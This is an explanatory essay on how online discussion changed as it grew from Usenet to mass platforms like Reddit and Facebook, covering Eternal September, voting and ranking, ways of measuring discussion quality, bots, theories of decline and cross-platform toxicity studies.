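# From Niche Forums to Mass Platforms: Growth, Low-Value Comments, Bots and the Quality of Online Discussion

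## From newsgroups to mass platforms, and how discussion quality is measured

Online discussion is written public conversation over a computer network, and it stays up for strangers to read. In the late 1980s a few hundred thousand people followed the largest such network, Usenet, many of them at universities and computer companies. Reddit, one of several mass platforms today, has about 130 million visitors a day. Many people who lived through this growth think the conversation got worse, and a newer complaint is that software now writes a good part of it. Testing these beliefs requires a reliable history and a definition of "worse", which researchers have defined in at least half a dozen ways.

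### Usenet and its Septembers

Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis conceived Usenet at Duke University in 1979. It had no central computer. Each participating machine, or site, kept its own copy of the messages and passed new ones to its neighbours. Readers chose among topics called newsgroups, which had names such as rec.sport.tennis. In a minority of newsgroups, a moderator approved each message before it went out. In the rest, messages went straight to all readers, and a reader who wanted to avoid someone could only add the name to a "killfile", a list of authors or words for the reader's own software to hide.

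Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who posted the standard guides for new users for eleven years, compiled early growth figures in *Some interesting news stats* (Spafford, 1988). He counted 3 sites and 2 messages a day in 1979, and almost 11,000 sites and 1,800 messages a day in October 1988, with an estimated 303,000 readers. The average message had become shorter, and he had the impression that longtime users were posting less. He expected 8,000 messages a day by the end of 1990 and could not imagine the network surviving that long in one piece. Brad Templeton replied the next day that modems and data compression had kept the cost of each link flat, but that people were spending more time reading "waste of time postings".

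Usenet did survive, and by late 1991 Brian Reid, a researcher at Digital Equipment Corporation, estimated that it had 40,000 sites and 1.8 million readers. He based the estimate on a program that volunteers ran at their sites to see which newsgroups people had opened. BMACLENN (1991), who passed the figures on to a mailing list in *Usenet, Listserv, and E-Journals*, suspected that both were too low.

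Each September, a new class of students got university accounts and joined Usenet, where they asked questions that the regulars had answered many times and broke customs they did not know. In *net.wars*, a journalist's account of these years, Grossman (1997) compares Usenet to a small college town that has to absorb a rowdy intake every autumn. The regulars wrote lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) for the newcomers and scolded those who had not read them. After a few months, the newcomers had learned the customs or left.

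"Eternal September" originally referred to the lasting influx of new users in 1993–94, which was too large for newsgroups to teach their customs to. People now use the term for any online community that faces such an influx. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, note that it has become the usual way to refer to the problems of successfully attracting newcomers.

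### Dating Eternal September

America Online (AOL), a commercial dial-up service for home users, opened its Usenet gateway to subscribers on 28 February 1994, after weeks of testing, according to *Do we misremember Eternal September?* (Driscoll, 2023). The more familiar date, September 1993, is wrong but appears in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, whose entry the blog kottke.org reproduces in *The September that never ended*.

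Messages from that week fit his date. On 28 February Dippold (1994), in *Incoming Alert*, warned the readers of one newsgroup that AOL was in its final tests. By 3 March people in the same thread were complaining that some AOL messages had arrived up to fifteen times, and AOL subscribers were defending themselves. Accounts that date the gateway to March 1994, including Grossman's, are therefore about right. Internet access had only been announced in September 1993, when the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the 21st, in *America Online to Provide Internet Access* (1993), that subscribers would "soon" get onto the Internet. Perhaps people later remembered the announcement as the event, but that is a guess.

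The joke about an endless September also predates AOL's arrival. Grossman traces it to the autumn of 1993, when Warren Burstein answered a clueless message from a subscriber of Delphi, a smaller commercial service, by saying that it is always September somewhere on the net. In January 1994, Dave Fischer wrote that "September 1993 will go down in net.history as the September that never ended". Driscoll points out that nobody in that thread mentioned AOL.

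Delphi had opened its own Internet gateway about a year before. Grossman's book dates this to early 1993, while *Still trying to make headlines* (Grossman, 1996) dates it to November 1992. *Delphi access* (jhwhit01, 1993), a newsgroup post, reproduces the company's press release, dated 9 December 1992. Delphi had only about 100,000 subscribers, fewer than the universities added every autumn, so its users can't have been the whole influx either. Driscoll reads the original joke as a complaint about the general opening and commercialisation of the Internet, which seems the best reading.

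Traffic figures support the same conclusion. UUNET, a company that ran a major Internet hub, counted 673,328 messages from 141,421 users in two weeks of January 1994, according to the guidebook *Your Internet Consultant*. That was about 48,000 messages a day, about 27 times Spafford's figure for 1988, and AOL had not yet connected. By 1997, AOL estimated that its subscribers posted 300,000 messages a day. So if a researcher splits a Usenet archive at September 1993 and labels the second half "after AOL", that half includes five months before AOL connected.

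People complained of decline even earlier. In *That's all, folks*, Spafford (1993) wrote in April 1993 that he was giving up posting his guides because people ignored nearly all the advice in them and were deliberately rude. Driscoll writes that by 1993, before the crowds came, Usenet already had a bad reputation for how it treated outsiders, and users with university addresses looked down on those who paid a company for access.

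### Forums, votes and feeds

Usenet use peaked in the 1990s and gradually declined after 2000, according to *Remembering Netizens* (2022), an interview with Ronda Hauben, who co-wrote an early book on the network. Discussion moved to the web. A web forum runs on one site with one owner, who can ban people and delete their posts, and who usually leaves daily moderation to volunteers. Most forum software put the thread with the latest reply on top, which kept slow conversations alive for weeks but also let anyone revive a dead one by posting a single word.

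Slashdot, a technology news site that Rob Malda founded in 1997, received so many comments that it had readers help moderate them. It gave a changing selection of regular readers a few points to use on raising or lowering the scores of other people's comments, on a scale from −1 to 5. Each reader could hide comments below a chosen score. Reddit, which Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian started in 2005, let all registered users vote on as many comments as they liked. A comment's score on Reddit is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

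Reddit consists of subreddits, which are communities organized by topic. Each has its own rules and moderators, usually unpaid, who can remove a comment no matter how many people like it. For years the company automatically subscribed every new user to a list of default subreddits, which made those subreddits grow far faster than the rest.

On Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, the reader gets a feed of items chosen by an algorithm. The algorithm estimates how likely that reader is to watch, share or answer each item and puts the most promising ones on top. Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, and Twitter, which had shown the newest posts first, turned to algorithmic ranking in 2016. With Reddit's voting, two readers of a thread who choose the same sorting see much the same order, but two users of a feed may have almost no items in common. A feed can also count an angry reply as a sign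 of interest, whereas on Reddit such a reply often comes with a downvote.

Facebook passed a billion monthly users in 2012 and three billion in 2023. Reddit had 116.0 million daily and 443.8 million weekly visitors in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in q3* (2025). A year later, Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, it had 130.3 million daily visitors. The company warned that this figure could drop by more than a tenth within the quarter if search engines keep sending fewer people.

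None of these numbers is directly comparable with the Usenet ones. Reid estimated readers, UUNET counted people who had posted, and Reddit counts visitors, including those who follow a link from a search engine and leave. According to Grossman, about 90 per cent of people in online communities in her day only watched. A platform can gain or lose millions of visitors with little change in who posts.

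### Four changes that arrive together

The claim that online discussion got worse as it grew conflates four changes: more people, a different mix of people, different software for ranking and moderating posts, and cheaper automation. AOL's arrival on Usenet involved some of each.

Posters in Dippold's thread spoke of 600,000 AOL members, and Grossman wrote of a million. As she says, even a small share of troublemakers in a group that size is a lot of people.

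The mix of users also changed, since the newcomers had computers at home, whereas the September students had mostly used university equipment. Wes Morgan, at the University of Kentucky, predicted in the thread that the newcomers would crowd into the newsgroups about PCs and Macs instead of spreading out as students did. Another poster thought they would prefer the social and political groups.

Grossman's chapter *The Making of an Underclass: AOL* retells an analysis by a user named Edward Reid, who blamed AOL's software for much of the bad behaviour. Subscribers paid $3.50 an hour and could not read or write offline, so they hurried. The program offered no way to quote the message being answered, and it blurred the difference between private and public replies. AOL also put alt.best.of.internet, a newsgroup strictly for reposting other people's best messages, at the top of its list of suggestions,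 and thousands of newcomers said hello there. Duplicate messages appeared because AOL's system was so slow that people pressed Send repeatedly, and the program queued every press.

Automation was the smallest part in March 1994, though within weeks two Arizona lawyers had flooded the newsgroups with an advertisement.

Some of the decline was also a matter of how regulars perceived newcomers. In late 1995 a member of the WELL, a San Francisco discussion service, posted a blank message to an unfamiliar newsgroup from an ordinary Internet account and received offers of help. A week later she did the same from an AOL address, and some of the same people abused her for it. Two messages in one newsgroup prove little in general, but she kept the content the same, which people who complain about newcomers almost never do.

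The four changes overlap on later platforms too. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, Reddit's daily users grew by 7 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent elsewhere, so the mix of users changed as the total grew. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the four changes unless three of them stayed constant.

### What researchers have counted as quality

"Discussion quality" is a broad term, and every study measures something narrower. The easiest measure to collect is a comment's vote score. Social Media Today credits Reddit's votes with raising the most helpful replies, and they often do. But people upvote what they enjoy or agree with, and they can vote only on what they have seen, so an early comment in a busy thread has an advantage over a better one posted late.

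Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the probability that readers would find a comment rude enough to leave the discussion. Developers train the classifier on comments that people have labelled. Many researchers have used Perspective, a free scoring service from Google. It will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers will no longer be able to score new archives with it and compare them with earlier results.

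Other measures use only the text, such as its length in words. Vocabulary is often measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat, so careful studies compare samples of equal length.

The number of replies a comment receives is easy to count but hard to interpret, since people reply to what annoys them as well as what fascinates them. Researchers also ask readers to rate comments, for example on how interesting or persuasive they are. These ratings get closest to what most people mean by quality, but they are expensive to collect, and the raters are rarely members of the community.

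On the subreddit r/changemyview, users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users give a "delta" to a comment that changed their view. The delta is the only measure covered here that records a comment's effect on a reader, but it is used only on this subreddit.

Diversity of ideas is a property of a whole thread. A common way to measure it is to use a language model to turn each comment into a vector, a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar vectors. The distance between vectors is then averaged over all pairs of comments.

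In an invented example, someone on r/changemyview argues that cities should abolish bus fares, and five comments follow. One is a stock joke ("Free buses? Mine never comes even when I pay"), and another just says "This." A transit planner goes through the costs at length. Another commenter calls the poster an idiot who has never seen a budget. Late in the day, a driver says that most assaults on drivers begin with quarrels over fares.

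| Comment | Upvotes / downvotes | Score | Toxicity | Words | Replies | Reader rating (1–5) | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 410 / 20 | 390 | 0.06 | 9 | 6 | 3.6 | no |
| "This." | 45 / 2 | 43 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | no |
| Planner | 22 / 1 | 21 | 0.03 | 180 | 3 | 4.1 | yes |
| Insult | 60 / 48 | 12 | 0.82 | 40 | 31 | 2.9 | no |
| Driver | 3 / 0 | 3 | 0.19 | 35 | 0 | 4.4 | no |

Each of the five comments ranks first on some measure. The joke has the highest score, "This." the lowest toxicity, the planner's comment the greatest length and the most deltas, the insult the most replies, and the driver's comment the best reader ratings. The joke and "This." have the two highest scores, though both are low-value comments, which add little for other readers. If the planner's 180 words include 110 different ones, the vocabulary ratio is 0.61, compared with the maximum of 1.0 for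 the joke. The driver's comment has a higher toxicity score than the joke because words like "assault" raise the scores classifiers give. Deleting the driver's comment would remove an idea from the thread, while deleting "This." would remove none, but a diversity measure based on distances may also rate the joke highly because it is off the subject.

Even the votes allow two orders. Since 2009 Reddit has offered a sorting of comments, "best", that asks what share of voters liked a comment and marks it down when few have voted. With n votes, a share p of them upvotes, and a constant z for the desired confidence, the comment's rank depends on

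(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which is the lower end of a confidence interval for the true share. With z = 1.28 the driver gets 0.65 and the insult 0.49, so the driver moves ahead of the insult, although its score is a quarter as large. A study that uses scores and a reader who sorts by "best" are looking at different threads.

### Bots and machine-generated text

A bot is an account run by software. Machine-generated text is text written by a language model, whether a bot or a person posts it. People use the two terms interchangeably, but a bot can also post text that no language model wrote.

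Many bots post no machine-generated text. On r/changemyview, an account called DeltaBot keeps count of the deltas, using sentences its programmers wrote, and moderators across Reddit use a similar bot, AutoModerator, to remove posts that match a rule. A spam account may copy popular old comments word for word, so that people wrote every line it posts. Conversely, someone who asks a chatbot for a reply and pastes it into a thread is posting machine-generated text from an ordinary human account. When software runs the account and a language model writes the comments, the account is a bot and its comments are machine-generated text.

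The methods of detection differ accordingly. Platforms look for bots by their behaviour, checking how fast an account posts, at what hours, from which network addresses and in step with which other accounts. Outsiders mostly lack those records, so they use text detectors, programs that estimate from the wording alone whether a language model wrote something. A text detector will miss a spam account that copies human comments and may flag a person who writes with a chatbot. A platform's bot filter is likely to do the reverse. If one source reports that a tenth of accounts are bots and another that a tenth of comments are machine-generated, the figures match only by coincidence, because they measure different things.

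## Theories of why larger groups might discuss worse

Researchers and people who run forums have proposed at least five reasons why discussion might get worse as a group grows. Readers may face more comments than they can read. Votes may favour the comments that are quickest to judge. The best members may leave, newcomers may arrive faster than regulars can teach them, and a bigger audience may draw more spam. Several of these could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, so researchers can in principle use an archive of old comments to tell them apart.

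### Too much to read

Suppose every member of a forum writes one comment a day and one member, Ana, reads 100 comments a day. If the forum has 200 members, she reads half the comments and comes across any given member about every other day. If it has 200,000 members, she reads one comment in 2,000 and, if those comments are picked at random, comes across a given member about once in five and a half years. What she knows about the larger forum therefore depends almost entirely on how its comments are ordered.

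Jones, Ravid and Rafaeli (2004), in *Information Overload and the Message Dynamics of Online Interaction Spaces*, asked how people behave when a group produces more messages than they can process. They list seven responses: trying harder, learning better ways to manage messages, ignoring some of them, writing simpler replies, putting messages aside for later, making more mistakes, and leaving. Experienced users have few new ways of managing messages left to learn, so they mostly leave or put in less effort. The theory implies a limit on how much conversation a group can sustain. Near that limit, replies should get shorter, short posts should get more of the replies, and members should come and go faster.

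The three researchers tested this on 2.65 million messages collected from 600 Usenet newsgroups over six months in 1999 and 2000. Replies averaged 126 words of new text in the quietest quarter of their sample and 107 in the busiest. A few very long messages can inflate the average of a small group, so they also ranked 1.5 million individual replies by length. Busier newsgroups still had shorter replies, but the ranking could not show by how much.

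Posts that started a discussion averaged 145 words, compared with 319 for posts that nobody answered. Despite this difference, a statistical model that combined length with the newsgroup's activity, its broad topic and a few other facts predicted whether a post would get an answer with only 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for guessing "no answer" every time. Turnover was high everywhere, with only 11.5 per cent of posters writing two months in a row, and it was higher in busier newsgroups (a rank correlation of −0.43 between activity and the share of posters who came back).

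These findings all fit the overload theory, but Jones and colleagues assumed that many newsgroups were overloaded without measuring it. They also compared different newsgroups, but following one newsgroup as it grew would be a better test, because busy newsgroups may simply attract questions with short answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out other explanations.

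Live chat gives clearer evidence, because the message load changes from minute to minute. Jones, Moldovan and colleagues (2008), in *Empirical evidence of information overload constraining chat channel community interactions*, found that no more than about 40 people post in a chat channel in any 20 minutes, even when hundreds are present. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016), in *Information Overload in Group Communication*, analysed 1.28 billion messages from Twitch, where viewers chat alongside live video. As a chat got busier, each person at first wrote more, since there was more to respond to. Past a certain rate, each person wrote less, more of the messages were copies, and each message contained less information, measured by how far the text could be compressed. Most individual users changed in this way too, so the pattern was not only due to busy chats attracting different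 people.

However, a chat message scrolls away in seconds, while a forum comment can be read later. A crowd that pastes the same line after a goal may also be enjoying itself. A good test for forums would be whether the same person writes shorter comments in a busy thread than in a quiet one on the same subject.

### What each new member brings and costs

*Membership Size, Communication Activity, and Sustainability* (Butler, 2001) combines the good and bad effects of group size in one model. Butler's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Cyberspace* (1999), contains an earlier version and the data. Members bring knowledge, time and attention to a group. Even a silent member enlarges the audience, which makes posting more worthwhile for others. Conversation turns these resources into benefits, such as answers and moral support, that attract and keep members, who bring more resources.

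Every message in an online group takes up some of every member's time but benefits only some of them. As a group grows, the number of possible pairs of members rises much faster than the membership, so people know a smaller share of the others. People also contribute less in a large group because they expect someone else to contribute.

These problems of size persisted in email groups, although many people in the 1990s expected computer networks to remove most of them. Butler studied four months of records from 206 unmoderated email lists in 1997. Larger lists gained more members each month, but they also lost more, both in number and as a share of their membership. Lists with more messages also had more people joining and leaving. Lists with a greater variety of topics lost more members but did not clearly gain more or fewer.

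Departures are a rough measure of quality, since people may leave a list because it has answered their question. Ridings and Wasko (2010), in *Online Discussion Group Sustainability*, point out that some turnover is not a bad sign and that problems start when a group loses more members than it gains. Butler's sample could show little of this decline because it did not include lists that had already collapsed.

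### Votes favour what is quick to judge

Paul Graham launched the programmers' forum Hacker News in 2007. In *What I've Learned from Hacker News*, Graham (2009) describes a problem with voting that he calls the Fluff Principle: on a site where users vote on links, the links that are easiest to judge take over unless someone takes measures against them. He explains that a reader has to do some work before voting on a new theorem, less for a cartoon, and none for a rant with a slogan as its title.

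In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people see a cartoon and a long essay in the first hour. Within seconds of seeing the cartoon, 300 of them upvote it. Only 50 read the essay, and 40 of those upvote it. The essay pleased 80 per cent of its readers and the cartoon pleased 30 per cent of its viewers, but the cartoon's score is 300 and the essay's is 40. The software then shows the cartoon to the next thousand people and puts the essay where few will find it.

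This bias is the same at any size, but growth can worsen its effects by increasing competition for space. If a forum gets 40 posts a day and one in 20 is a cartoon, the two cartoons leave 23 of the front page's 25 places for other posts, including essays. If it gets 4,000 posts a day with the same mix, 200 cartoons compete for those 25 places and can fill them all, so readers may see only cartoons even though most posts are something else.

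Graham's own site is a partial counterexample. Its weekday visitors grew from about 1,600 to 22,000 in two years, but he thought the front page still had roughly the stories it would have had at the start. He was not sure why. He had banned the most common kinds of fluff, such as kitten pictures and political diatribes, and editors reworded titles that were rallying cries. The principle makes an exception for sites that take measures against fluff, and this may have been one.

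He was less confident about comments but thought the median one might have got somewhat worse. He thought the most dangerous bad comments were short jokes, especially put-downs, because it is easier to be funny than informative in a few words. These are a site owner's impressions, but they suggest testing whether quick-to-judge posts take a growing share of the top places as a forum grows, while their share of all posts stays the same. If they do, banning them should restore the old front page without any change in membership.

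### The best members leave

Another theory is that discussion gets worse because of who stays. In physics, evaporative cooling happens when the fastest atoms escape from a trap and the average energy of the rest falls. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to cults, not online forums, in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). After a failed prophecy, the most sceptical members leave, and the remaining group is more fanatical on average even though nobody in it has changed their mind.

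The designer Xianhang Zhang applied the idea to online communities in *Social Software Sundays #2* (2010). The most valued contributors notice that they no longer get much from the community, and they leave. That lowers the average quality, so the next most valued contributors leave as well. Zhang also gives a reason for the initial decline. If anyone can join, the people with the most to gain from joining are those below the group's current level.

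As an example of this chain, suppose five members write comments worth 10, 8, 7, 6 and 5 points, an average of 7.2. Each stays as long as the group's average is at least 70 per cent of their own level. Two newcomers at 3 points join, and the average drops to 6.0. The member at 10 needs 7.0 and leaves. The average is now 5.3, and the member at 8, who needs 5.6, leaves too. That lowers the average to 4.8, and the member at 7, who needs 4.9, also leaves. The average is then 4.25, which is high enough for everyone else to stay. The newcomers' comments lowered the average by 1.2 points, and the departures lowered it by another 1.75.

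If the members had accepted 60 per cent instead of 70, nobody would have left. So evaporative cooling can happen but isn't inevitable, and a forum could grow for years before a small further drop set it off.

The economist Albert Hirschman described a related danger for firms and organizations in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, first published in 1970. In a reprinted extract, Hirschman (1994) argues that when the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members leave, "voice" becomes fatally weak because too few people remain who would complain and press for improvement. On a forum, the first people to leave may also be the ones who used to downvote bad jokes and report spam.

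Veterans leave for many reasons, including new jobs and boredom, so their departure alone is not enough to support the theory. If the theory is right, those who leave should have written better comments, by some stated measure, than those who stay, and the gap should widen after an influx of new members. Veterans should also leave more slowly from similar forums that did not grow.

Zhang advises giving valued members a special status. Graham had tried something similar, showing the names of users with the highest average comment scores in orange, but dropped it because it split a united community into haves and have-nots.

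### Newcomers arrive faster than regulars can teach them

The regulars attributed Eternal September to newcomers who were no worse than anyone else but had not yet learned the group's customs. Graham also thinks behaviour matters more than who the users are. He saw people post the same link to Reddit and Hacker News, with an angry comment on one and a subdued version on the other. He also observed that people answer dumb jokes with dumb jokes, so a newcomer who mostly sees other newcomers' comments will learn from those.

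Suppose a forum has 1,000 regulars, each willing to correct one newcomer a month. They can correct every newcomer if 600 people join in a month, but if 3,000 join, 2,000 go uncorrected and make up half of the membership by the next month.

The outcome then depends on how many of the taught newcomers go on to teach others. If all of them do, the number of teachers doubles every month, and the backlog is gone by the fourth month even with 3,000 arrivals a month. If only one in ten does, the backlog grows for a year, to almost 15,000 untaught newcomers, before it starts to shrink. A lasting September therefore requires more than a large intake. Either the intake must keep growing, or most newcomers must never become teachers, or the old teachers must give up, as Spafford did with his guides in 1993.

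If customs are the problem, the damage should depend on how fast a forum grows relative to its size. A forum with a million members that adds 1 per cent a month should be fine, while one with 500 members that doubles in a week should suffer, then recover once the influx stops. The overload and vote-selection theories don't predict this recovery, because the forum is still large.

### Spam follows the audience

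The remaining mechanism does not involve the members' behaviour at all. A spammer makes a profit whenever

response rate × value per response > cost of a message.

If a sale brings $20 of profit and a message costs 2 cents to send, the sender breaks even when one recipient in 1,000 buys. If the cost falls to a tenth of a cent, one in 20,000 is enough.

The revenue from a spam comment on a forum grows in proportion to the number of people who see it. A comment that 50,000 people see brings in a thousand times as much as one that 50 people see, and it costs the same to post, so growth alone can make a forum worth spamming.

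Cheaper text has the opposite effect, because it makes small forums profitable to spam. If 50 people see a comment on a hobby forum and one reader in 100,000 would buy, the expected return is 1 cent, so a spammer stays away when posting costs 2 cents. If 1.5 of those 2 cents pay for writing and a language model makes writing almost free, the cost falls to about half a cent and the forum becomes a target.

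But the cost also includes the account, which the spammer loses when a moderator bans it. If the account makes up 1.5 cents of the cost and the writing half a cent, the spammer still loses money even if the text is free. So whether language models bring spam to small forums depends on the price of accounts as well as the price of text. If the theory is right, spam should spread from large forums to small ones as text gets cheaper, and it should spread least where new accounts are hard to get.

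### The case for size

Larger groups also have advantages. If one person in 1,000 can answer a question, a forum of 200 people has an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such person, while a forum of 200,000 has about 200 of them. Butler cites experiments in which larger online groups came up with more ideas than smaller ones, whereas in face-to-face brainstorming the drawbacks of size usually outweigh the benefits.

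If a group grows by adding the same kinds of people, the average quality of its best 10 per cent stays the same, but its best 100 comments get better. Readers with limited time care about the best fixed number of comments, not the best percentage. The best 100 comments of the day are the top half in the forum of 200 and the top 0.05 per cent in the forum of 200,000.

How much Ana gains depends on the ranking. Suppose comment quality in both forums follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The table gives the average quality of the 100 comments she reads for different correlations between a comment's rank and its quality.

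| Correlation of rank with quality | Forum of 200 | Forum of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect ranking) | 112 | 153 |
| 0.3 | 104 | 116 |
| 0 (no relation) | 100 | 100 |

Even with the weak correlation of 0.3, the comments she reads in the large forum are about 12 points better. The large forum's average comment could get worse by that much, most of a standard deviation, before the small forum would be better for her. If votes mostly reward quick jokes and the correlation is near zero, the advantage disappears, and what she reads gets worse by as much as the average does. Much of the disagreement about size is therefore about how well ranking works. Members who remember a better forum and researchers who find a stable average could both be right.

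A ranking can only choose among comments that someone has written, and contributions may not keep up with membership. Dev, Geigle and colleagues (2017), in *The Size Conundrum*, studied Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on separate topics. They found that a formula from economics fits the output of these sites well:

answers = A × questions^α × answerers^β,

where A, α and β are constants for each site. When β is below 1, each additional answerer adds less than the one before. If β is 0.5, for example, four times as many answerers will write only twice as many answers to the same questions. If α and β together come to less than 1, a site that doubles both its questions and its answerers gets less than twice as many answers, and the number of answers per question falls.

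On most of the sites, the share of questions with at least one answer fell as the number of users grew. Dev and colleagues attribute this to a stable core of people who stay active for long periods, while later arrivals take part differently and the least active contributors cannot replace the most active. They did not measure the quality of the answers. Sites also get older as they grow, so the decline may partly reflect a shortage of easy questions left to ask. Still, the result weakens the simple argument that more people means more help.

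Large groups can also split into smaller ones. Zhang distinguishes "plazas", where everyone sees everyone else, from "warrens", which consist of many small spaces and grow by adding more of them. He estimated that Facebook, which is mostly warrens, had grown 500-fold since he joined, but that his own experience of it had become only perhaps half as good, because a stranger in Brazil had almost no effect on what he saw.

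Small spaces have their own problems. Zhang says they are hard to start, because a newcomer in an empty room does not know where to go, and that trouble in them is harder to notice. The email lists in Butler's sample averaged 168 members and 33 messages a month, and he concluded that silence was a more common problem than too many messages.

The chance of getting an answer also depends on how a group splits. If 200,000 people split at random into 1,000 forums of 200, the chance that someone in the asker's forum can answer a given question drops back to 18 per cent. If they split by topic, as on Reddit, the people who can answer questions about bus timetables mostly end up in the forum where others ask them.

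## Comment archives spanning three decades

Most theories about size predict changes in the comments. Replies should get shorter as people face more of them, and rudeness should rise when newcomers outnumber the regulars who could teach them. Researchers can look for these changes in old comments without relying on anyone's memory. A research group centred on Sapienza University of Rome collected comments from eight platforms, dating from 1989 to 2023, and published one large study of their toxicity and another of their language. Toxic comments were about as common on Usenet as on Twitter. Comments got shorter on most of the platforms that the group could follow for several years.

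### Toxicity on eight platforms

*Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) scored about 500 million comments with Perspective and counted those scoring above 0.6 as toxic. By that rule, only the insult in the invented thread about bus fares would count. Nearly all of the paper's 25 datasets cover one topic on one platform, such as vaccines on Twitter or politics on Usenet.

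| Platform | Years | Comments (millions) | Toxic share, lowest to highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usenet | 1989–2005 | 5.7 | 5–9% |
| YouTube | 2006–2022 | 24.0 | 4–7% |
| Facebook | 2009–2017 | 365.2 | 4–6% |
| Twitter | 2010–2023 | 68.6 | 7–8% |
| Voat | 2013–2020 | 3.5 | 10–19% |
| Gab | 2016–2018 | 14.6 | 13% |
| Telegram | 2017–2022 | 2.6 | 2–12% |
| Reddit | 2018–2022 | 1.9 | 1–9% |

In 20 of the 25 datasets, fewer than 10 per cent of comments were toxic. The other five came from Voat, Gab and a group of conspiracy channels on Telegram. Voat had a reputation as a free-speech alternative to Reddit, and Gab's terms allow all speech that the First Amendment protects.

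Usenet had no ranking algorithm and few moderators, yet its figures are close to Twitter's, which makes it hard to argue that feeds created online rudeness. The comparison is weaker evidence about Eternal September, because the table in the paper gives one share for each dataset's whole span, so a jump in 1994 would not show up. Three of the four Usenet datasets also begin in 1992 or later, when the network already had well over a million readers. Although the collection covers 34 years, about three quarters of its comments come from news pages on Facebook and only about 1 per cent from Usenet.

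Toxicity varies more between Reddit communities than between decades. About 1 per cent of comments in r/science were toxic, compared with 9 per cent in r/news, although both use the same voting system. The subject and the moderators seem to matter more than the age of the platform.

*Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, a 2025 survey of the field, concludes from both of the group's studies that algorithms may not create bad conversation but often expose and amplify habits that people have everywhere. The figures fit that conclusion, but they could also reflect differences in moderation. Facebook and YouTube use software and paid reviewers to remove abusive comments, while most Usenet messages stayed up. If 15 of 100 comments are toxic and moderators delete 10 of those before a researcher collects the rest, the archive contains 5 toxic comments out of 90, or 5.6 per cent.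 People could therefore be writing more abuse than they did on Usenet even though the archives show the same level.

### Long threads

Avalle and colleagues also grouped the threads in each dataset by length and calculated the average share of toxic comments in each group. The share rose with length in almost every dataset. When they randomly shuffled the "toxic" labels among the comments, the rise nearly always disappeared, so it was not due to chance. Two other classifiers and a lower toxicity threshold of 0.5 gave similar results. Longer threads were less toxic only in Usenet's politics newsgroup.

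Long threads did not become more toxic as they went on. When the researchers cut them into equal pieces, in order of time, the share of toxic comments stayed nearly flat from the first piece to the last. The researchers also measured participation as the number of different users divided by the number of comments, so 20 comments by 15 people give 0.75. Participation fell as threads went on, in much the same way in toxic and non-toxic threads.

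The long threads were more toxic from the start. If a recipe gets 10 comments, none of them toxic, and a post about a referendum gets 500, with 10 per cent toxic throughout, the longer thread is more toxic even though neither got worse. Avalle and colleagues think disagreement is part of the reason. In the four datasets where they could estimate people's politics from the news outlets those people liked or shared, longer threads had a wider spread of political views as well as more toxicity.

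In all but one of the datasets tested, toxicity was also higher when comments were arriving fastest than just before. In Voat's politics threads, for example, the median toxic share rose from 15 per cent before the peak to 20 per cent during it. The peak can come at different points in different threads, which may be why this rise does not show in the average over all threads.

Software developers show a similar pattern at a much lower level. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found that between 0.62 and 1.08 per cent of conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, were toxic each month from January 2024 to January 2025. Among the rare conversations with chains of four or more mentions, 3.11 per cent were toxic.

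If toxicity stays flat within threads, adding comments does not by itself make a thread ruder. But a reader who always opens the busiest threads will see more insults than the average comment would suggest, and a growing forum probably has more of those threads. That reader could truthfully report a decline in civility that the average does not show. The data also exclude people who read the insults and decided never to post, as Avalle and colleagues acknowledge.

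### Users over their years on a site

*Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024) did find a change over time. It followed 2.9 million accounts on the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles, and a random sample of a million Reddit users who wrote 123 million comments. It used Perspective's "severe toxicity" score, which has a stricter definition than the score in the Rome study.

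Until about 2013, users on both sites became less toxic the longer they stayed, but after that they grew more toxic with time on the site. Blumer and Kleinberg repeated the Reddit analysis using the share of a user's comments that received more downvotes than upvotes, which doesn't depend on wording. They found the same reversal, but it came about two years later. Other vote-based measures, such as how evenly votes were split, did not show it.

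The early pattern fits regulars teaching newcomers their customs, and the later pattern fits that teaching no longer working. But users get older as the years pass, so the same curves would also appear if everyone on the site, old and new, had become ruder after 2013. Blumer and Kleinberg did not tie the change to the growth of particular communities, and they say smartphones and political polarization, which developed in the same years, deserve study.

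They also found that the busiest users on Reddit were more toxic than occasional ones from their first comment, while the busiest users on Wikipedia were the least toxic. The people who write most of the comments therefore set a different tone on each site, and neither the claim that heavy users always improve a discussion nor the claim that they always spoil it fits both.

### What a toxicity score leaves out

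These results depend on Perspective, which has well-known flaws. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. According to the review, Perspective scores each text without information about who is speaking to whom, so it cannot distinguish friends trading mock insults from strangers who mean them. It also gives high scores to African-American English and to slurs that a group has reclaimed, and it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. One abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

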